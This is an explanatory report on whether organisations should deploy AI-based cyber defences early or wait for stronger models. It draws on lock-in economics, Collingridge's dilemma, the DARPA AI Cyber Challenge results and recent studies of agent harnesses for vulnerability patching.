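# Deploying AI defences early: what they teach, and how to avoid being stuck with designs that stronger AI outgrows

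## The choice between deploying a defence now and waiting for stronger AI

AI-based defences use AI models to protect against threats, such as by finding and repairing software flaws, watching networks for intruders, or screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop buyers from obtaining the makings of a dangerous pathogen. An organisation can put such a system into real use with today's AI, or wait for stronger AI that is expected to build a better one. The first option, called early defensive deployment, brings protection and experience sooner, but it can also leave the organisation with suppliers, formats and habits that later prevent it from adopting the better system.

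The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, faced a version of this choice in 2026. That spring the AI company Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations but not to the public. In April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model, although some other government agencies did. Most organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for exploitable flaws, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026) from two days earlier. In June agency technology leaders complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*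 (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got full access that month, still without clear guidance.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 7 July, citing unnamed sources, that a team at CISA, the US cyber agency, was running Mythos over federal source code as a pilot (*US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). The model flags possible flaws, and people must then verify and fix each one (Tarre, 2026, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*).

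CISA could have waited until December for a stronger model. By then, other models had far surpassed Mythos Preview's April results on tests of breaking into networks. Those tests do not measure how well a model audits source code, but a scanner built on a December model would probably find more. However, waiting would have meant five months in which nobody scanned the code with a model of this kind, and staff would have begun learning in December instead of July.

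If replacing a defence took no money or effort, deploying now and replacing it later would usually be the right choice. CISA would then lose little by starting with Mythos: the fees, the staff time, and any harm from a weak scanner's false alarms and the false confidence it creates. Much of the case for waiting therefore depends on how difficult and expensive the defence would be to replace.

### Lock-in and its causes

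Economists have studied that cost for decades. Most of the examples below come from Puffert's history of railway gauges in *Path dependence* and from Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Later outcomes depend on earlier choices or accidents, and not only on which option is best | Trains at 300 km/h run on a track width first used for horse-drawn coal carts |
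| Installed base | The equipment, software and users already committed to a technology | All the track, wagons and locomotives of one gauge |
| Network effect | A technology gains value for each user as more others use it | A telephone becomes more useful with every new subscriber |
| Switching cost | Everything a user must spend or lose to move from one system to another, including retraining, recertification and lost data | An office that changes its software pays for its staff to learn the new package |
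| Lock-in | Users keep a technology although a better one exists, because moving costs too much or needs others to move too | A railway keeps a gauge its engineers think too narrow because the connecting lines use it |

Puffert points out that the railway gauge persists even though none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still running. Railways almost never replace track and rolling stock together, so whatever they replace has to fit the equipment they keep. Similarly, an agency that changes its AI model every few months could have none of its first-year models left and still follow the report format, approval procedure and database layout that it designed around the first one.

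Lock-in can also follow from a reasonable first decision. Klemperer observes that in the nineteenth century there was clearly a chance that someone would later develop a better keyboard than QWERTY, but it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. Economists still dispute how much better the later rivals were, but either way, typists who learned at once benefited at once, while later generations bore most of the burden of a poor standard. Similarly, an agency choosing a scanner can benefit immediately and leave most of the burden of a poor choice to the agencies that later have to exchange data with it.

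Farrell and Klemperer write in *Coordination and Lock-In* that lock-in makes it harder for customers to change supplier, whether or not they could have foreseen a better offer. Buyers of AI-based defences usually can foresee one. A buyer in 2026 knows that a better model is coming, but not who will make it or what it will need from the systems around it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began from the premise that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and are able to change it, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to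 justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 designers could have changed it easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everybody could see the damage, but much else had come to depend on the car as it was. He called this growing interdependence entrenchment, which means that people have to change many other technologies in order to change one developed technology.

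*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the two conditions conflict. A technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic and social life. Deployment therefore supplies the missing knowledge but also reduces some of the freedom to act on it. At CISA, staff can learn from each month of scanning which kinds of warning are worth their time, while they also build up more procedures that depend on this particular scanner.

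Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He expected mistakes and advised people to prefer decisions they could correct. He called a decision corrigible if the people who made it can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can also undo quickly and cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out his practical advice. When nobody knows in advance what it would cost to remedy a mistaken decision, which he called the "control cost", he preferred options with low fixed costs because there is less to write off. He also favoured keeping several options open, and many small units over a few large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By these tests, a three-month trial on a few codebases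 is a much better choice than a single platform for the whole government with its own data centre and a ten-year contract, even if both run the same model.

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money. A developer cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, so it must decide how much to spend. But the price of corrigibility and the severity of the errors it guards against are hardest to estimate at the stage when Collingridge wants people to buy it. Someone who could not predict anything would have no reason to choose the flexible option over any other. Croy adds that a less flexible option may be the reasonable choice when a problem is urgent.

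The objection is sound against a general rule that every technology should be corrigible, but it has less force here. Croy himself remarks that foresight about most technologies lies somewhere between ignorance and certainty, and that people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. Buyers of an AI-based defence can at least predict with confidence that a stronger model will outclass the one inside it, probably within the life of an ordinary contract. That justifies paying something to be able to replace the model, but it does not settle how much, or whether the same money should go into making everything else replaceable too.

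### The argument for building tools that will not last

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argue that people who work on catastrophic risks should speed up particular protective uses of AI, such as information security tools and systems that monitor for pandemic pathogens, instead of leaving the timing to the market. They think it may be possible to bring commercially obvious applications forward by a few weeks or months, and those with weaker incentives by many months or even years. They do not believe that anyone can bring an important application forward by decades.

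They argue that gains of that size can matter because, in a period of rapid progress, AI systems a few months apart may differ greatly in ability. A short head start can also change the order of events. If a screening system for DNA orders is working before AI can help a novice design a pathogen, the outcome may be very different than if the screening comes later.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think scaffolding can be worth building even though the next generation of models may make it obsolete. Scaffolding, which many engineers now call a harness, is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, context, steps to follow and limits. It can considerably improve a model's performance on a task. They think this can justify building it if the boost comes in a critical period or if the benefits compound, for instance because the tool speeds up the production of good data for the task. They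 also advise using AI somewhat before it seems useful, since early users learn sooner how to automate their work. That includes finding self-contained tasks with clear inputs and outputs, using standard templates, writing clear documentation, and keeping examples of good work on which later systems can train.

Forethought does not recommend deploying defences early in every case. Where people can realistically wait and have the work done with little effort later, it suggests they turn to something else in the meantime. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) explains in more detail why early work may have little lasting value. The market may fill the gap anyway, or automation may make the work trivially easy to repeat. New systems may also be unable to use the work or have no need for it, as happened to earlier generations of translation software when deep learning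 arrived. Forethought therefore suggests aiming for near-term gains, or for things that depend less on the design of any one model. It expects a carefully curated dataset to stay useful longer than a harness written for a specific model.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt present no measured case of an early tool that proved worth building, so their conditions (a critical period, or compounding benefits) matter as much as their conclusion. They also worry mainly that an early tool will disappear too soon and waste its makers' effort. Lock-in is the opposite failure, in which an obsolete tool stays in use. Their appendices treat path dependence chiefly as an opportunity, since a safer way of building AI that becomes common early might stay common, but path dependence can also keep a mediocre vulnerability scanner in use.

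### Why months matter

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest network in every completed run. That network has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. (The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may do less.) Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said such attacks were getting cheaper largely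 because attackers can combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so ordinary good practice still helps a great deal. Defenders are also finding flaws faster. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a single month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, which also quotes a June alert from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

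Organisations do not move at that speed. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricting the strongest models to trusted defenders gives them a head start, but that the time is wasted unless they use it to build working tools and put them where they are needed. In June they estimated that openly downloadable models were about eight months behind the leading ones. A hospital or a water utility may need much of that time to learn how to supervise a new tool and fit it into its operations without disrupting them. If it delays this work until a better model arrives, it will get that model's protection later than if it had started with the current one.

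Buyers who deploy early cannot easily tell how well a defence works. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. Experts GAO consulted also cited cost, a shortage of AI skills and difficulty with integration. One policy option in the assessment is for organisations to keep a fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case the AI system fails or becomes unavailable.

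### What a decider has to work out

Someone in CISA's position, or someone judging its decision afterwards, has eight questions to answer. The later ones depend on the earlier.

1. What would real use teach that testing in a laboratory, or watching others, would not?
2. Which parts of the system will stronger AI make obsolete, and which will keep their value?
3. Once a better design exists, what would hold users to the old one?
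4. When technology outgrew earlier security standards, how long did people take to replace them, and what did the delay cost?
5. Do the protection and the lessons gained in the meantime outweigh the likely cost of switching, and would a small pilot secure most of them?
6. On what do users have to agree now so that their systems work together, and what can they leave open?
7. Which contract terms would let the buyer leave its supplier?
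8. How should engineers build the system so that others can replace it, and what evidence should lead its owners to retire it?

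## What early use teaches that testing and waiting do not

Some faults in a new system appear only after people put it to work. In *Learning by using* (1983), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that accounts of innovation had overlooked what people learn about a technology by using it. One of his examples is the jet engine, which may cost only 30% as much to maintain after ten years of service as it did at first, because its users have learned how to look after it. In another, Bell Laboratories underestimated how hard it would be to program an electronic telephone exchange to respond correctly to everything callers did, and its engineers could remove the remaining faults only by letting the exchange carry real calls.

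A buyer deciding whether to deploy an AI-based defence early needs to know how many of its faults will be like this. If a good enough test would reveal them all, the buyer could test now and deploy a better system later.

### Faults that appeared only in the factory

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced the early problems of two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed to help attach chips to circuit boards in its own factories. One used a laser to check the dots of solder paste on each board. The other, a robot arm with a camera, placed each chip on its dots. Factories had been using the first for 18 months and the second for two years when the research began. The researchers found 27 problems that had appeared since installation, that users thought serious enough to repair, and that somebody had traced to a cause. Users or developers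 had known about five of them before installation, but nobody had expected the other 22.

For each surprise, the researchers then asked what information would have let the designers avoid it, and where that information was during the machine's design.

| Where the information was during design | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 | The factory had sent only green boards as samples. It also used yellow ones, on which the camera could not make out the metal markings |
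| In the designers' hands, but they did not see that it mattered | 10 | The laboratory used adhesive tape instead of solder paste, to avoid the rules on hazardous materials. On real paste, the chips slid sideways |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 5 | Operators found that they had to adjust positions constantly, and wanted quick access to a command buried in a menu |
| Nowhere yet: other engineers created it later | 2 | Engineers thinned the plastic film on the boards for an unrelated reason, and the laser began to measure the wrong layer |

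Von Hippel and Tyre explain why it is difficult to design a test that would have caught the first fifteen problems, although this was possible in principle. A circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight, flexibility and chemical composition, and the colour began to matter only when an engineer chose a camera and lighting that did not work with yellow boards. Factory staff did not mention the yellow boards because they did not know the designers would be interested. Once the machine was in the factory, engineers did not have to guess which property mattered, because they could look for the reason when the machine failed. Most mismatches with existing conditions were discovered within a month of installation.

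No test could have revealed the other seven, because their causes did not exist yet. People in the factory kept changing things to solve their own problems, and the designers could not predict those changes.

Two machines at one company are a poor guide to the proportions to expect elsewhere, and the count leaves out any problem that nobody had diagnosed. The distinction is still useful for AI-based defences, because testers can reproduce an existing fact in the laboratory if they realise it matters, but not one that people will create only after the system arrives.

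### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was the largest competition so far for cyber reasoning systems, which are AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition using the code of all seven finalist systems, the organisers' database and discussions with every team. Many of these researchers had competed, several for the winning team, so their judgements of rival designs deserve some caution, but the scores come from the organisers' records.

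Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score. The challenges came from 24 real open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written by hand so that they would not be in any AI model's training data. Some challenges covered a whole codebase and others a single recent change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching software, points out that any one failure could therefore stop a system for good.

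The scoring rules rewarded submissions according to how much work they would save a developer. An input that proved a flaw, usually by crashing the program, earned up to two points and a patch up to six. A correct verdict on a warning from another tool earned up to one. These values fell by half over the time allowed. Teams could also link their findings about the same flaw, for up to seven points if the links were right and a loss of up to seven if they were wrong. Finally, the organisers multiplied a team's total on each challenge by an accuracy factor, which the winner, Team Atlanta, gives as

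1 − (1 − a)⁴

where *a* is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal, teams had found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). Better methods explain only part of the improvement. The final also gave teams hundreds of times more money and several days instead of one, and it left out the Linux kernel.

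### What running the systems revealed

The organisers learned early that two of their rules were faulty. In the semifinal, a team could score a patch only if its own system had also proved the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. In the final, the organisers judged patches against the proofs from all the teams. The semifinal had also required a lot of separate engineering for each software project. The final instead used OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that builds and tests more than a thousand open-source projects the same way.

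The teams learned that their systems broke easily. *Two-year Recap* (2025), by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes how the team's system scored nothing on some semifinal challenges because of build errors the team had never tested for, not because of flaws in its methods. Three unscored rehearsals before the final exposed new faults with each increase in scale. In the first rehearsal, the store of test inputs grew so large that the system spent its time compressing and decompressing it, and one component could not read code written in a newer version of C. In the second, the team hit its AI suppliers' request limits, and the software that passed messages between components crashed under the load.

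A rule about file names nearly stopped Team Atlanta's system from writing patches. The system was never supposed to patch code that exists only to run tests. In every earlier example, that code had "fuzz" in its file path, so the team told the system not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, an integration test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, and the system would have refused to patch anything in them. None of the projects in the final turned out to have such a name. Like the designers who had seen only green boards, the team had mistaken a sample for the full range of cases.

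In the final, stability explained most of the differences in score. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori both competed well at first, then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was Wireshark, which compiles into 47 separate test programs of about 20.9 gigabytes each and can fill a disk. The system from another team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled all its work, never recovered, and finished with 9.6 points. Even the winning system failed on every Java challenge from one project, Apache POI, but it kept signalling that it was running, so an operator who watched only that signal would have thought it was examining the project.

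These breakdowns also meant that systems missed easy flaws. Fuzzing is an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no AI, on the final's challenges and found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. It did well on the C projects (30 of 40) and badly on the Java ones (4 of 23). Six of the seven finalist systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that it could not, mostly thanks to their language models, so the AI clearly added something. But the systems also missed flaws that fuzzing could find, for mundane reasons:

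- Some projects came with their own versions of tools, which replaced the ones that the system had installed.
- One flaw crashed the program only on the second run. Systems that checked each crash with a single run discarded valid proofs.
- Five separate flaws sat in one function, a few lines apart. Several systems treated them as duplicates.
- One flaw showed up only with a particular error detector switched on. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the flaw correctly.

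The researchers estimate that a system that reliably ran only fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the competition's top three. This estimate slightly favours the simple methods, because the fuzzer ran in ideal laboratory conditions and only on the test programs that could reach a flaw, whereas the competitors had to search everywhere. Even so, a buyer comparing two early defences should probably care more about whether each keeps running on unfamiliar code than about which has the more capable model.

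The problem with patches was less visible, because many that passed automatic checks were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave every vulnerability, with an input that triggered it, to a minimal patching agent from the winning system and to Claude Code, a general coding agent. An automatic check rebuilt the program, tried the input again and ran the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed, and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 to be wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Several others capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing the cause. The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, but about a sixth to a fifth of their patches were still wrong.

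Those agents ran on models from 2025, and current models make fewer such mistakes. However, a stronger model does not improve the tests used to check its patches. If a project has no test for the colour at the edge of a picture, a patch that spoils that colour will pass whichever model wrote it, and somebody who knows what the software is for has to notice the error.

### What nobody could find out afterwards

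Zhang and colleagues often could not tell why a system had failed. The organisers had designed their data collection mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which of their records to send. A low score could result from a weak method, an outage or a poor strategy, and the data did not show which. The Wireshark explanation therefore remains a hypothesis.

To get around the gap, the researchers ran their own experiments, which took nearly 9,000 processor-hours of fuzzing and two person-weeks of expert review. They learned which flaws a competent system should have handled, but not what had gone wrong inside the systems that failed to handle them. They also could not tell which of a system's many techniques had earned it points.

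Some people who could have used the lessons also waited a long time for them. After the results came out, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that DARPA had not yet released all the data to competitors. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the maintainer of curl wrote that in October 2025 he was still waiting for details of some scans of his project.

Two years of work and $29.5 million in prizes did not automatically produce an explanation of what worked. Anyone who deploys a defence partly to learn from it has to decide beforehand what to record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests log intermediate results, the steps behind each decision and the state of the surrounding system, and that they run a simple baseline system alongside for comparison. Both suggestions apply equally to an ordinary deployment.

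For a government agency scanning its own code, this would mean recording the model version, the exact code examined, the reviewer's verdict and the reason for it for every warning. The log would not include flaws the scanner missed, so the agency would also have to plant some known flaws or keep an ordinary fuzzer running on the same code. All this takes staff time. The log would also list unrepaired weaknesses useful to an attacker, so the agency must protect it at least as well as the code.

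### Contests, simulations and shadow runs as substitutes

The AI Cyber Challenge is weak evidence for early deployment, because the teams learned about full disks, request limits and failed builds before any hospital or water company depended on their systems. An integration test caught the problem with Team Atlanta's naming rule, and any test that included Wireshark could have shown how much disk space it needs. Software is also much easier to copy than a factory, so a laboratory can test a scanner on the actual code it will examine, not just samples. A buyer can therefore learn much of what it needs to know about this kind of defence without relying on it.

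But the systems had also adapted to the contest's own environment. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months after the final, all seven remained largely unusable outside their original teams. Each relied on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down, although four teams had published a version or a guide for running their systems locally. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. When Chin and colleagues moved parts of it to a single computer, assumptions about installed tools and file locations often broke on new projects. Two years of competition had not exposed these faults, though each part took only between one and a little over four person-days to adapt. The adapted system then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

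Competitors also adapt their systems to a contest's rules. Team Atlanta's winning system could write patches for flaws that it had not proved, but the team switched this ability off to protect its accuracy score, so the final could not show how good those patches would have been. Three other finalists built systems that attempted such patches, and Theori's produced three correct ones, by Team Atlanta's account. Planted flaws also have limits as a test. In *AIxCC curl details*, curl's maintainer writes that he had heard of a plan to put old, genuine flaws back into the code, but that the organisers did not do this for curl. He also suspected that the planted flaws were harder to find because the tools reported so many other possible problems. Another AI tool had recently given his project a list of more than 600.

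The largest gap in what testing teaches concerns the people who receive the results. During the final, the systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, and specialists reproduced 27 of them to report to the projects. In *Hack to the Future*, an account from the group that managed the reporting, Woeste explains that some did not count as security problems. Apache POI, for instance, warns its users to expect any type of exception when they process documents, so a finding that a document causes an exception is of no interest to the project. A test bench could have included this warning, which was already in the project's documentation, but people did not see that it mattered until they prepared to send real reports to maintainers.

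Other lessons depend on how people react, so nobody can look them up in advance. Chin and colleagues recall that curl stopped paying people to report flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google sent them valid bugs without patches. A contest could not have predicted either reaction, because it has no reviewers to exhaust, and it could not have shown how quickly anyone would install a patch. Finalists in the Pentagon's contest submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, but health-care organisations take an average of 491 days to patch their software, as an ARPA-H official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*.

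A simulation can be only as good as its designers' knowledge of the real setting. Von Hippel and Tyre accept that a complete and accurate simulation would produce every failure in the laboratory, and they mention flight simulators so good that airlines count the hours as flying time. But they have in mind an environment that stays the same. Testing with tape in place of solder paste was also a simulation, and its designers did not know what they had left out.

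In a shadow run, the system receives live data but nobody acts on its output. This removes most of the guesswork about inputs, since the ones testers didn't anticipate turn up sooner or later. It also shows how many warnings a scanner produces in a normal week and, if reviewers check them, how many are right. But it can't show whether staff will stop reading the warnings in the third month, or stop checking them because the first hundred were correct. Nor does it reveal hidden errors in patches, since a patch that nobody installs can't break anything.

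Attackers are even harder to imitate. The engineers who thinned the plastic film disrupted the laser by accident, but an attacker looks for changes that will disrupt a defence, and has little reason to look until the defence is in the way. Hired testers can try the tricks they know. The contest had a mild version of this, because teams could submit inputs that broke their rivals' patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* describes how the company's system did so deliberately. Such testers make a defence stronger before it goes live, but they cannot reveal what thousands of strangers with their own aims will try.

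An organisation that waits can also read about other people's experience. Thanks to Zhang and colleagues, any buyer can now ask a supplier what happens when the disk fills up. Experience that depends on local detail is less useful elsewhere. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings contain different clues to a problem and offer different resources for solving it. A hospital can learn from somebody else's pilot that reviewers get tired, but not how many warnings its own three engineers can handle in a week.

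### Sorting the unknowns before deploying

A buyer can use these differences to decide how much real use it needs. It starts by listing what it does not know about the defence, and crosses out every item whose answer would not change what it does. For each item left, it asks where the answer is. If the answer already exists in code, documents or records, the buyer can copy them onto a test bench. If it depends on how staff or customers will respond, only live users can supply it, and if it depends on how opponents will respond, only live attackers can. For a scanner that looks for flaws in an agency's code, the list might begin like this:

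| Unknown | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Does the scanner run on all of the agency's code, including the largest and oldest projects? | Test bench, with complete copies and not samples |
| What share of flaws does it miss? | Test bench, with planted flaws and old ones put back |
| What happens when the AI supplier has an outage or refuses requests? | Test bench, by cutting the connection on purpose |
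| Which true findings do the software's owners consider harmless? | Test bench for whatever their documents cover, then live users |
| How many warnings a week can the owners deal with? | Live users |
| Do reviewers grow careless once the scanner is usually right? | Live users, over several months |
| Do its patches damage something that no test covers? | Expert review first, then live users |
| Can an attacker write code that the scanner wrongly passes as safe? | Hired testers for known tricks, live attackers for new ones |

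The test-bench items should come first, because they take the fewest resources and because the agency can learn nothing about reviewers from a system that cannot build the code. A shadow run can follow, to find facts about the live data that nobody thought to include on the bench. The agency needs people to rely on the scanner only after that, and it can keep its existing protection in place while they do. It cannot control when attackers appear, and if a small pilot attracts none, the last item will stay open however long the pilot runs.

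Learning from live use does not require many sites. Rosenberg quotes an economist of the electric power industry who thought that, in the first two or three years of a major advance, perhaps two to six pioneering units were enough for the whole industry. Some faults appear only after a unit has run for years, and building more of the same units does not reveal them sooner. AI-based defences show many of their faults sooner than power stations do, but if reviewers grow careless after six months, running the defence at fifty sites instead of one will not bring that problem to light any earlier. Extra sites are worth adding for learning only if they differ, for example in their code, their staff or the attackers they attract.

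The buyer can then estimate the value of the answers that only live use would give and compare it with the cost of getting them. If a test bench can answer every question left on the list, the protection alone has to justify deploying early.

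## Which parts of a design stronger AI makes obsolete

An agency that replaces the AI model in its code scanner usually keeps the harness, the software around the model. Engineers designed the harness for an earlier model, so some parts may do nothing for the new one or even hold it back, but others stay as useful as before. A buyer who can tell these parts apart can spend money on the parts of an early defence that will last.

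### Guesses about what a model cannot do

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a part that became useless when a better model arrived. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an agent Anthropic built for long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop too early as it approached this limit, so the engineers made the harness clear the window. The later Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets became "dead weight".

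The resets were based on a guess about what the model could not do, and engineers build many such guesses into a harness. They split a task into small steps because they expect the model to lose track during a long one, or choose which files it sees because they expect it to look in the wrong place. With a stronger model, these precautions cost money and can rule out a better approach. For example, many harnesses pass every tool result back to the model in full, even a whole table when it needs one column. Opus 4.6's accuracy on a test of web research rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let it filter such results with its own code.

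A better model can also make a useless feature useful. Anthropic let several models summarise their earlier work so they could continue past their context limit. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on the web research test no matter how large an allowance it had for this, but with the same set-up Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Engineers may therefore want to retry features they rejected for an older model.

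Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in telling customers to rely on them. But *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which covers models from several companies, also reports that many improvements tuned to one model shrink, disappear or do harm with a newer one. Tuning may not carry over between different companies' models either. Instructions to make 50 or more tool calls stopped Claude models from reasoning for too long without checking anything, but Gemini and Grok models often took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it.

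In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of work on problems such as chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use growing computing power eventually did better. The essay covers decades of research, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a particular harness will last through a two-year contract. Tests of actual security systems are a better guide to that.

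### General agents against purpose-built systems

General coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine a model with a harness for ordinary programming. They were already fairly good at repairing security flaws in 2025, when Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the AI Cyber Challenge's 63 vulnerabilities in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with ten combinations of five newer models and four general harnesses. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. Nobody adapted the agents to the task. The researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and the weakest about 36.

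The model mattered more than the harness. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved the results, while switching harnesses for the same model usually changed them by only a few patches. Two models did better in GitHub's Copilot than in their own maker's harness. Each combination ran only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences. All four harnesses were general-purpose, so the test doesn't show how much a purpose-built one would have added.

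Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, using 19 Java vulnerabilities from the contest. They rebuilt three kinds of patching system: a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent with special tools for searching and editing code, and a team of agents with separate roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three systems repaired 10, 13 and 8 vulnerabilities respectively, while Claude Code repaired 16 using the same model. With GPT-5, the three systems repaired 12, 12 and 13, so the team of agents was the worst of the three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the best with GPT-5. The researchers counted a repair as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so the totals may include some incorrect repairs.

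*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) studied systems that test websites by attacking them, using 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. On GPT-5, plain Codex solved 67.3% on average, while a purpose-built system called MAPTA had reported 76.9%. On GPT-5.2, Codex solved 79.8%, while PentestGPT V2, also purpose-built, had reported 85.0%. On GPT-5.5, Codex solved 92.3%. Each change of model added 12.5 points to Codex's score, more than either purpose-built system's lead over Codex on the same model. Extra security instructions did not help. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two runs without them, and between 58 and 68 with them.

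These comparisons are loose because Dhakal and colleagues took the purpose-built systems' scores from earlier publications rather than rerunning them. The two purpose-built systems also differ from each other, so the smaller lead on GPT-5.2 does not show that either harness was losing its value. The researchers let Codex spend more per task on the newer models, but that explains little of its improvement, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks (86%) within the original limit of 75 cents.

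In September, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) published a stricter comparison, *PatchBench*, which tested eight general agents and the contest's top three systems on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding code so that a model could not simply repeat a fix from its training data. They also chose flaws whose cause lay away from where the program crashed. A patch had to stop the original crash and related ones, pass the project's tests, and keep the program's output on harmless inputs the same as a correct repair would.

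| System | Type | Model | Vulnerabilities repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |
| OpenHands | General | GPT-5 | 42.3% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Purpose-built | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | Purpose-built | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | Purpose-built | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% |

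This resembles what happens when an agency puts a new model into an old harness. Atlantis did worse than the leading general agents, even though it could spend up to $20 per task and they were limited to $5. A higher limit would not have helped the general agents much. Codex rose to 61.5% with a $15 limit and did no better with $25.

Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's result to components designed for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of its patching agents can change only one function per patch. Another rewrites the whole patch from a fixed template at every attempt. These rules made up for poor planning in earlier models, but with current ones they waste money and prevent the agent from exploring the code freely.

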